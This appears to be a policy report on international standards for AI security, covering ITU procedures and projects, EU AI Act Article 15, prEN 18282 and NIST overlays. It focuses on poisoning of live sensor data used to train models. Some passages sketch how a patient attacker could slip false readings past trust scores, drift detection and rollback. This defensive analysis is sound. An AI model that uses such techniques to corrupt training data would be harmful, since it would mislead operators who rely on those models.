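An ITU study group, a committee that covers one technical field, adopts a proposal as a work item and appoints editors to write the text. ITU lists the item as "under study" until the group considers the text mature. The text then follows one of two routes.

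The traditional approval process is mainly for texts with policy or regulatory implications. The study group first "determines" the draft, meaning it judges the text ready for a decision. ITU then asks governments whether the group may consider approving it at a later meeting. Under the rules in ITU (2024), the invitation to that meeting must arrive at least three months ahead, and at least 70% of the governments that reply must agree. Even then, a single government can block approval at the meeting.

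A determined text is not yet a standard. According to ITU's *Executive Summary* (2026) of a meeting of Study Group 17, which handles security, the group approved ten determined texts in June 2026 but failed to approve an eleventh, on digital watermarking.

The alternative approval process is faster and is meant for other technical texts. Here the study group "consents" to the draft instead of determining it. ITU's *About AAP* describes the next step as a Last Call, normally four weeks long, in which governments and certain paying members can comment. If the comments raise problems, the group's experts try to resolve them, and a further review of about three weeks may follow. Recommendations approved by either process have the same status.

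### Who can take part

Governments belong to ITU as Member States, while companies and other organisations have to pay to join. ITU's *Membership fees* lists yearly prices of 31,800 Swiss francs for full Sector Membership, 10,600 for an Associate and 3,975 for a university, with reductions for some poorer countries. According to ITU's *Membership categories*, Sector Members and universities can contribute to every study group, while an Associate has to choose one.

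ECNL (2025), a European organisation that supports civil society groups, calls these fees very high, if not prohibitive. It notes that an organisation needs one of these memberships to take part formally in a study group. A charity concerned about faulty fraud detectors would pay the same fee as a company that sells fraud detectors.

Participation is uneven for reasons besides the fees. At Study Group 17's June 2026 meeting, South Korea and China together supplied about 151 of the 221 written contributions, or 68%, and the United States supplied one. ITU counted 410 participants from 54 countries, so many delegations came to discuss texts others had written, though they could still propose changes or oppose approval.

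### Trust in data from connected devices

The ITU project most relevant to live data is Y.IoT-FETA. Study Group 20, which covers the Internet of things (IoT), adopted it in September 2025. It is still under study, with a target date in the last quarter of 2027, and will follow the alternative approval process. ITU's *Framework for Ensuring Trust of AI Data across Distributed Systems* (2025) lists the project's supporters as the South Korean government, Daejeon University, the Korean research institute ETRI, and the operators China Unicom and China Telecom.

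The IoT consists of sensors, meters and machines that exchange data over a network. Y.IoT-FETA covers systems with three levels: devices, intermediate nodes and the cloud. In a factory, a thermometer might send readings to a gateway in the same building. The gateway combines them with readings from other machines and passes the result to a distant data centre for training.

ITU's *Security threat analysis for artificial intelligence of things on devices* (2025) explains that intermediate nodes filter and summarise raw data before uploading them, to save time and bandwidth. This can hide poisoned data. If a gateway uploads only the average of fifty thermometers, a sensor that reads five degrees too high raises that average by 0.1 degrees, and nobody in the data centre can tell which sensor was wrong, or whether any was. The gateway has to check the readings itself or send evidence along with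 the average.

The planned framework addresses this with four elements:

- Data trust validators, which would assess data at the different levels.
- Confidence filters, which would presumably use the results to decide which data the system relies on.
- Feedback and recovery mechanisms, which would deal with anomalies and drift while the service is running.
- Trust propagation, which would carry an assessment made at one level to the next.

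ITU has published only a one-paragraph summary, so how these elements would work together is guesswork. In one possible design, the gateway's validator checks that a temperature reading has a valid signature, is recent and agrees with a second thermometer. It gives the reading a trust score of 0.9 out of 1. The data centre's filter accepts readings that score above 0.8 for training. If a sensor's scores keep falling, the data centre alerts the factory, removes the sensor's recent readings from the training set and restores an earlier model.

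Such a design could stop many faults and some attacks, depending on details that ITU hasn't made public, including how the system combines scores. Suppose the device, the gateway and the data centre each score a reading 0.9. The filter rejects the reading if the system multiplies the scores, which gives 0.73, but accepts it if the system uses the lowest score, 0.9. Multiplying makes sense only if the three checks can fail independently, which they can't if they all rely on the same thermometer.

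A confidence filter could also give doubtful data less weight instead of discarding it. If three thermometers on one machine show 60, 60 and 70 degrees, and the system gives the third a confidence of 0.3 and the others 0.9, the weighted average is 61.4 degrees instead of the plain average of 63.3. But if the third sensor is an attacker's and has behaved well for months, it may also have a confidence of 0.9, and the weighted average would then be the same as the plain one.

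Feedback could even help an attacker. If the validators learn what is normal from the readings they have accepted, small false increases will gradually shift their limits, as happened to the network detector in the Boiling Frog attack. ITU's summary lists anomalies and drift together as things to handle, but gives no method for telling an attack from a real change in the machinery. Experiments suggest that telling them apart usually requires evidence from outside the data stream.

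Recovery raises a similar problem. In the earlier bearing sensor example, restoring the previous week's model would undo only the latest 0.2 degrees of the attacker's shift. ITU's summary doesn't explain how a system would choose an older model that the attack hadn't reached.

The summary also leaves open whether "AI data" means the data that train a model, the inputs to a finished model, or both. It doesn't mention poisoning or describe an attacker, so the validators may be meant only to catch errors from worn sensors and lost messages. The project's editors may already have dealt with these points in their draft, but because it is a framework, it may describe the functions a system needs and leave its operator to set the numbers.

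### Four related ITU projects

X.2211 is the furthest along of the draft standards. ITU's *Security requirements for artificial intelligence systems* (2023) lists the draft's supporters as the South Korean government, Soonchunhyang University, ETRI and KISA, the country's internet security agency. Study Group 17 determined the draft on 10 June 2026, nearly three years after it was registered. It is meant to add detailed requirements to the high-level mitigations in ISO/IEC 27090, and it covers six stages of an AI system's life, from planning to operation and maintenance. These include data preparation and maintenance, so X.2211 could cover retraining on live data, although the public summary mentions neither retraining nor poisoning.

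ITU has asked governments for their views on X.2211, and its *Circulars* had no notice of approval as of 26 November 2026. Study Group 17 plans to hold its next full meeting in Geneva in the second half of January 2027, which is probably the earliest X.2211 could be approved. X.2212, a document on federated learning, is at the same stage.

X.rg-dis concerns generative AI. China Mobile and China Unicom support it, and ITU's *Requirements for guidelines for data interaction security in training and inference stages* (2025) gives a target of December 2027. The plan includes three modules, which would inspect training data, users' inputs to the finished model, and the model's outputs. Only the training module could stop poisoning directly, yet ITU doesn't include altered training data in its list of threats, which covers harmful inputs, abnormal behaviour by users and inappropriate outputs. If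 a chatbot learns from its conversations, however, a harmful input could later become training data.

X.sgAIoT, which China Unicom and China Telecom support, will give security advice for AI on connected devices. ITU's *Security guidelines for Artificial Intelligence of Things on Devices* (2026) has no status or target date, but Study Group 17 included the project among its new work items in June 2026.

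The December 2025 threat analysis covers the same subject and suggests what the advice might address. It describes false labels, altered features and other forms of data poisoning. It also warns that someone could hold a strong magnet near an electricity sensor and cause an AI system to cut the power. That attack is evasion, and becomes poisoning only if the system later learns from the false readings. ITU says the damage from data poisoning lasts "until retraining or correction", which is reasonable only if engineers retrain on clean data.

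X.iot-dt covers checking the security of IoT data on devices too weak to run ordinary security software. China Mobile and MIIT, China's industry ministry, support it. Each security goal would become a statement that a computer can test, according to ITU's *Technical requirements for verification of IoT data security* (2025), and each application would include only the goals it needs. A water company might require every reading to carry a valid signature and arrive within ten seconds. Such tests would give an auditor something definite to check, which EN 304 223 often doesn't. They would still pass a false reading from a tampered sensor, unless one of the goals required its readings to agree with another instrument's.

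China Mobile submitted the *4th Revised baseline text for X.iot-dt* (2026) to ITU in August. The target for X.iot-dt is January 2027, but that may be the target for determination rather than final approval, since X.2211 had a target of June 2026 and reached only determination that month. If so, X.iot-dt could not become a standard before a later meeting in 2027.

| Project | Supporters | Target date | Latest known status |
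|---|---|---|---|
| Y.IoT-FETA | South Korea, Daejeon University, ETRI, China Unicom, China Telecom | Last quarter of 2027 | Under study |
| X.2211 | South Korea, Soonchunhyang University, ETRI, KISA | June 2026 | Determined on 10 June 2026 |
| X.rg-dis | China Mobile, China Unicom | December 2027 | Under study |
| X.sgAIoT | China Unicom, China Telecom | None given | New work item in June 2026 |
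| X.iot-dt | China Mobile, MIIT | January 2027 | Under study, fourth revised draft in August 2026 |

### No project on poisoned real-time data

No public project at ITU, ISO/IEC, ETSI or the engineering association IEEE appears to have the poisoning of real-time data as its stated scope. Y.IoT-FETA comes closest because it deals with anomalies and drift in running services. Study Group 17 adopted 71 new work items in June 2026. Many of them are on AI, but none has "poisoning" in its title.

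*Review of EU and international standards* (Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues, 2026) covers 886 published and draft standards from five committees of ISO/IEC, ETSI and the European bodies CEN and CENELEC. The researchers collected them for an EU project on AI in safety-critical equipment and selected four drafts that the project might influence. Two concern functional safety, one is a general framework for trustworthy AI, and one covers the evaluation of computer vision. None is about poisoned live data, but the researchers were not looking for poisoning in particular, and they did not include ITU or IEEE.

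In July 2025, ETSI also announced two pieces of work on parts of the problem (ETSI, 2025). The first was on measures of data trustworthiness and led to its 18 quality metrics. The second was a study of how to govern data from sensors in cities, factories and transport networks. ETSI didn't mention poisoning in describing either one.

Although no project is dedicated to poisoned live data, a broad standard such as X.2211 could contain a detailed clause on it, and outsiders wouldn't know until publication. But the editors of broad standards have many other threats to cover, and may give this one only a sentence on "checks", as EN 304 223 did.

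### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a law adopted in 2024, addresses some of these concerns in two parts of Article 15, which applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

Article 15(4) requires developers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. The Act calls this a feedback loop, and it can arise without an attack. Suppose an AI system ranks job applicants and learns from the careers of those the company hires. If it wrongly gives low scores to applicants from one district, the company hires few of them, and the system receives little evidence to correct the mistake.

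Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems, whether or not they keep learning, to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on the training data, which the Act calls data poisoning. The Act defines training data as any data used to fit a model's parameters, so a live stream counts once the model learns from it.

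Both duties apply to a system that learns from its own decisions. An attacker could push the hiring system toward a mistake with a few false applications, and the feedback loop could then preserve that mistake after the attack ended. A developer who treated bias and security as separate tasks might miss this risk.

Many of the systems discussed so far may fall outside Article 15. The Act classes AI for judging people's creditworthiness as high-risk but makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud, so our invented bank's fraud detector would probably not be covered. AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity is also high-risk. An explanatory passage in the Act gives water pressure monitoring as an example but excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. Article 15 might therefore not require a plant's intrusion detector to resist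 poisoning, even though it would require this of a model that monitors the same plant for dangerous pressure.

Under the Act, a high-risk system normally needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that change as they learn, Article 43(4) doesn't count a change as substantial if the developer planned it in advance and included it in the original assessment and documentation. This gives developers a reason to limit how much a model may change. A developer who had documented a maximum total change could show that a weekly update stayed within the plan, but the Act doesn't specify how precise the plan must be.

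These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay because the supporting standards were late. Under its proposal, the duties would apply no later than 2 December 2027 to systems in sensitive areas such as hiring and public utilities, and no later than 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. The European Parliament and the member governments had to agree to the change, so a company should check the current text of the Act before relying on either date.

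### The European cybersecurity draft

CEN and CENELEC, which develop many of Europe's standards, are drafting prEN 18282 on cybersecurity for AI systems ("prEN" marks a draft European Standard). It is meant to set out how to protect training data, which Article 15 doesn't do. In 2023, the Commission asked the two bodies for a standard with technical and organisational measures against attacks on AI, and gave data poisoning as an example.

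The standard will have more legal weight than EN 304 223. Once CEN and CENELEC publish it, the Commission can cite it in the EU's *Official Journal*. A company that follows the standard will be presumed to meet the Article 15 requirements it covers, but only after that citation. A company that uses another method has to show that its method meets those requirements.

CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's original deadline of April 2025. In October 2025, they decided to speed up the whole set of AI standards, aiming to make them available by the end of 2026. One measure lets them publish a draft without a separate final vote if national standards bodies support it in the public enquiry. In February 2026, Mavroyiannos and colleagues reported that a related draft on trustworthy AI, prEN 18229, was still being written, with a vote forecast for 30 September. The forecast does not cover prEN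 18282, but a vote that late would leave little time for changes before the end of 2026.

The drafting committee has to decide how specific prEN 18282 should be. If the standard only asked for "appropriate" measures against poisoning, it would repeat the wording of the Act, and following it would prove little. If it required one particular filter, it could commit companies to a defence that an adaptive attacker might soon defeat. Between these extremes, it could require each developer to describe the attacker it has prepared for, test its defences against an attacker who knows how they work, and state how much the model may change before someone must investigate.

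### NIST's control overlays

In the United States, NIST is developing security control overlays for AI. They build on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security measures for computer systems, which federal agencies must use. An overlay selects the measures that suit one type of system and explains how to apply them. Organisations that already follow the catalogue would not have to learn a separate set of rules for AI.

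NIST set out the plan in an August 2025 concept paper, with five proposed uses: generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. Predictive AI includes fraud detectors and models that predict machine failures.

Many of the catalogue's measures contain blanks that an organisation must fill in, such as how often to review its logs or which information to check for unauthorised changes. An overlay can suggest values or explain how to choose them. For systems that learn from live data, one such blank could hold each operator's own limit on total drift.

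The final text of the overlays will determine whether they do this for retraining. The catalogue's existing measures are strongest on access, logging and integrity, but those measures do little against false data from an authorised device.

### One general standard or rules for each sector

A general standard has practical advantages. Many AI suppliers sell to several industries and would prefer to follow one document. Small industries might never get a standard of their own. Writing a standard also takes a long time, as it did for X.2211, and a dozen sector committees would need many of the same specialists.

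The case for sector rules is that different kinds of data need different checks. A water plant can compare a tank's level with the flow through its pipes, but a bank can't use a physical law to work out how much a customer should spend. The bank also has to allow for labels that arrive weeks late, while an engineer can test a thermometer the same day.

ITU is taking both a general and a sector-specific approach. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) security*, which sets out the remit of the responsible team in Study Group 17, covers general protection against model poisoning as well as threats specific to healthcare, finance, transport and manufacturing. In June 2026, the study group determined X.2211, a general draft standard, and agreed on a separate technical report about AI that monitors electricity networks.

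The two approaches need not conflict. A general standard could require operators to set their own limits on drift, and sector documents could specify what to measure drift against, such as a calibrated thermometer or a sample of payments that investigators have confirmed by phone. But if the general standard comes first and the sector documents never follow, operators will have to set limits without a reference for measuring drift.

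### Overlap between standards bodies

Several groups are working on closely related subjects. Y.IoT-FETA belongs to Study Group 20, while X.sgAIoT, X.iot-dt and X.2211 belong to three different teams in Study Group 17. ETSI, ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC each have their own standards for AI security and data quality.

In 2024, ITU's members told Study Groups 17 and 20 to agree on how to divide their work on IoT security. A joint group first met to do this in September 2025 (ITU, 2025). Another joint group is working on a definition of "trust". One of its leaders, Gyu Myoung Lee, is also an editor of Y.IoT-FETA, which may help to keep the definition and the draft standard consistent. ITU also lists ETSI and ISO/IEC committees as contacts for the project, but this doesn't oblige anyone to agree.

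The term "model poisoning" already has conflicting meanings. Vassilev and colleagues use it for direct changes to a model's parameters. In ITU's December 2025 threat analysis, it means adding deceptive examples to the training data, and in the AI Act it means manipulating pre-trained components used in training. If a contract required protection against "model poisoning", it could refer to any of these three attacks, and a supplier could defend against only one and claim to have met the requirement.

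Some overlap may still be worthwhile. Study Group 20 knows how connected devices work and Study Group 17 knows how attackers behave, so each could notice problems the other missed. This would help only if they read each other's drafts before the texts are final.

Members also disagree about how much support a new project should need. One proposal would have required supporters from at least two countries. An objection in ITU papers was that two members should be enough, wherever they come from. Of the five projects described here, only Y.IoT-FETA lists supporters from more than one country. The rule would have made the other four find a foreign supporter first, which could have slowed them but might also have exposed duplication earlier.

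### Closed drafts and public review

ITU publishes short summaries of its projects but restricts most drafts to people with a member account. This restriction covered even the determined text of X.2211, which governments were already considering for approval (ITU, 2026). It also covers the latest draft of X.iot-dt. ITU normally makes Recommendations free to download after approval, when outsiders can no longer influence the text.

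NIST usually publishes its drafts and invites comments from anyone, and it opened a public discussion channel for the overlays. CEN and CENELEC hold a public enquiry through national standards bodies, but only once a draft is fairly complete.

Closed drafting has some advantages. Companies may speak more openly about weaknesses in their products if competitors and journalists can't read every proposal. Early drafts also change often, and a customer might mistake an abandoned clause for a requirement. These advantages are much smaller for a determined text, which the study group has judged ready for a decision.

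Hiding drafts from attackers is not a good reason for secrecy either, because attackers will be able to read the final standard. Public review would let researchers attack a proposed check before companies had to rely on it. A specialist in poisoning might notice within an hour that a trust score recalculates its limits from the data it is testing, as ETSI's accuracy metric did. The same flaw would be harder to fix after approval. ITU's rules usually discourage changes to an approved Recommendation for about two years, except to correct significant errors or make additions that don't alter what members agreed.
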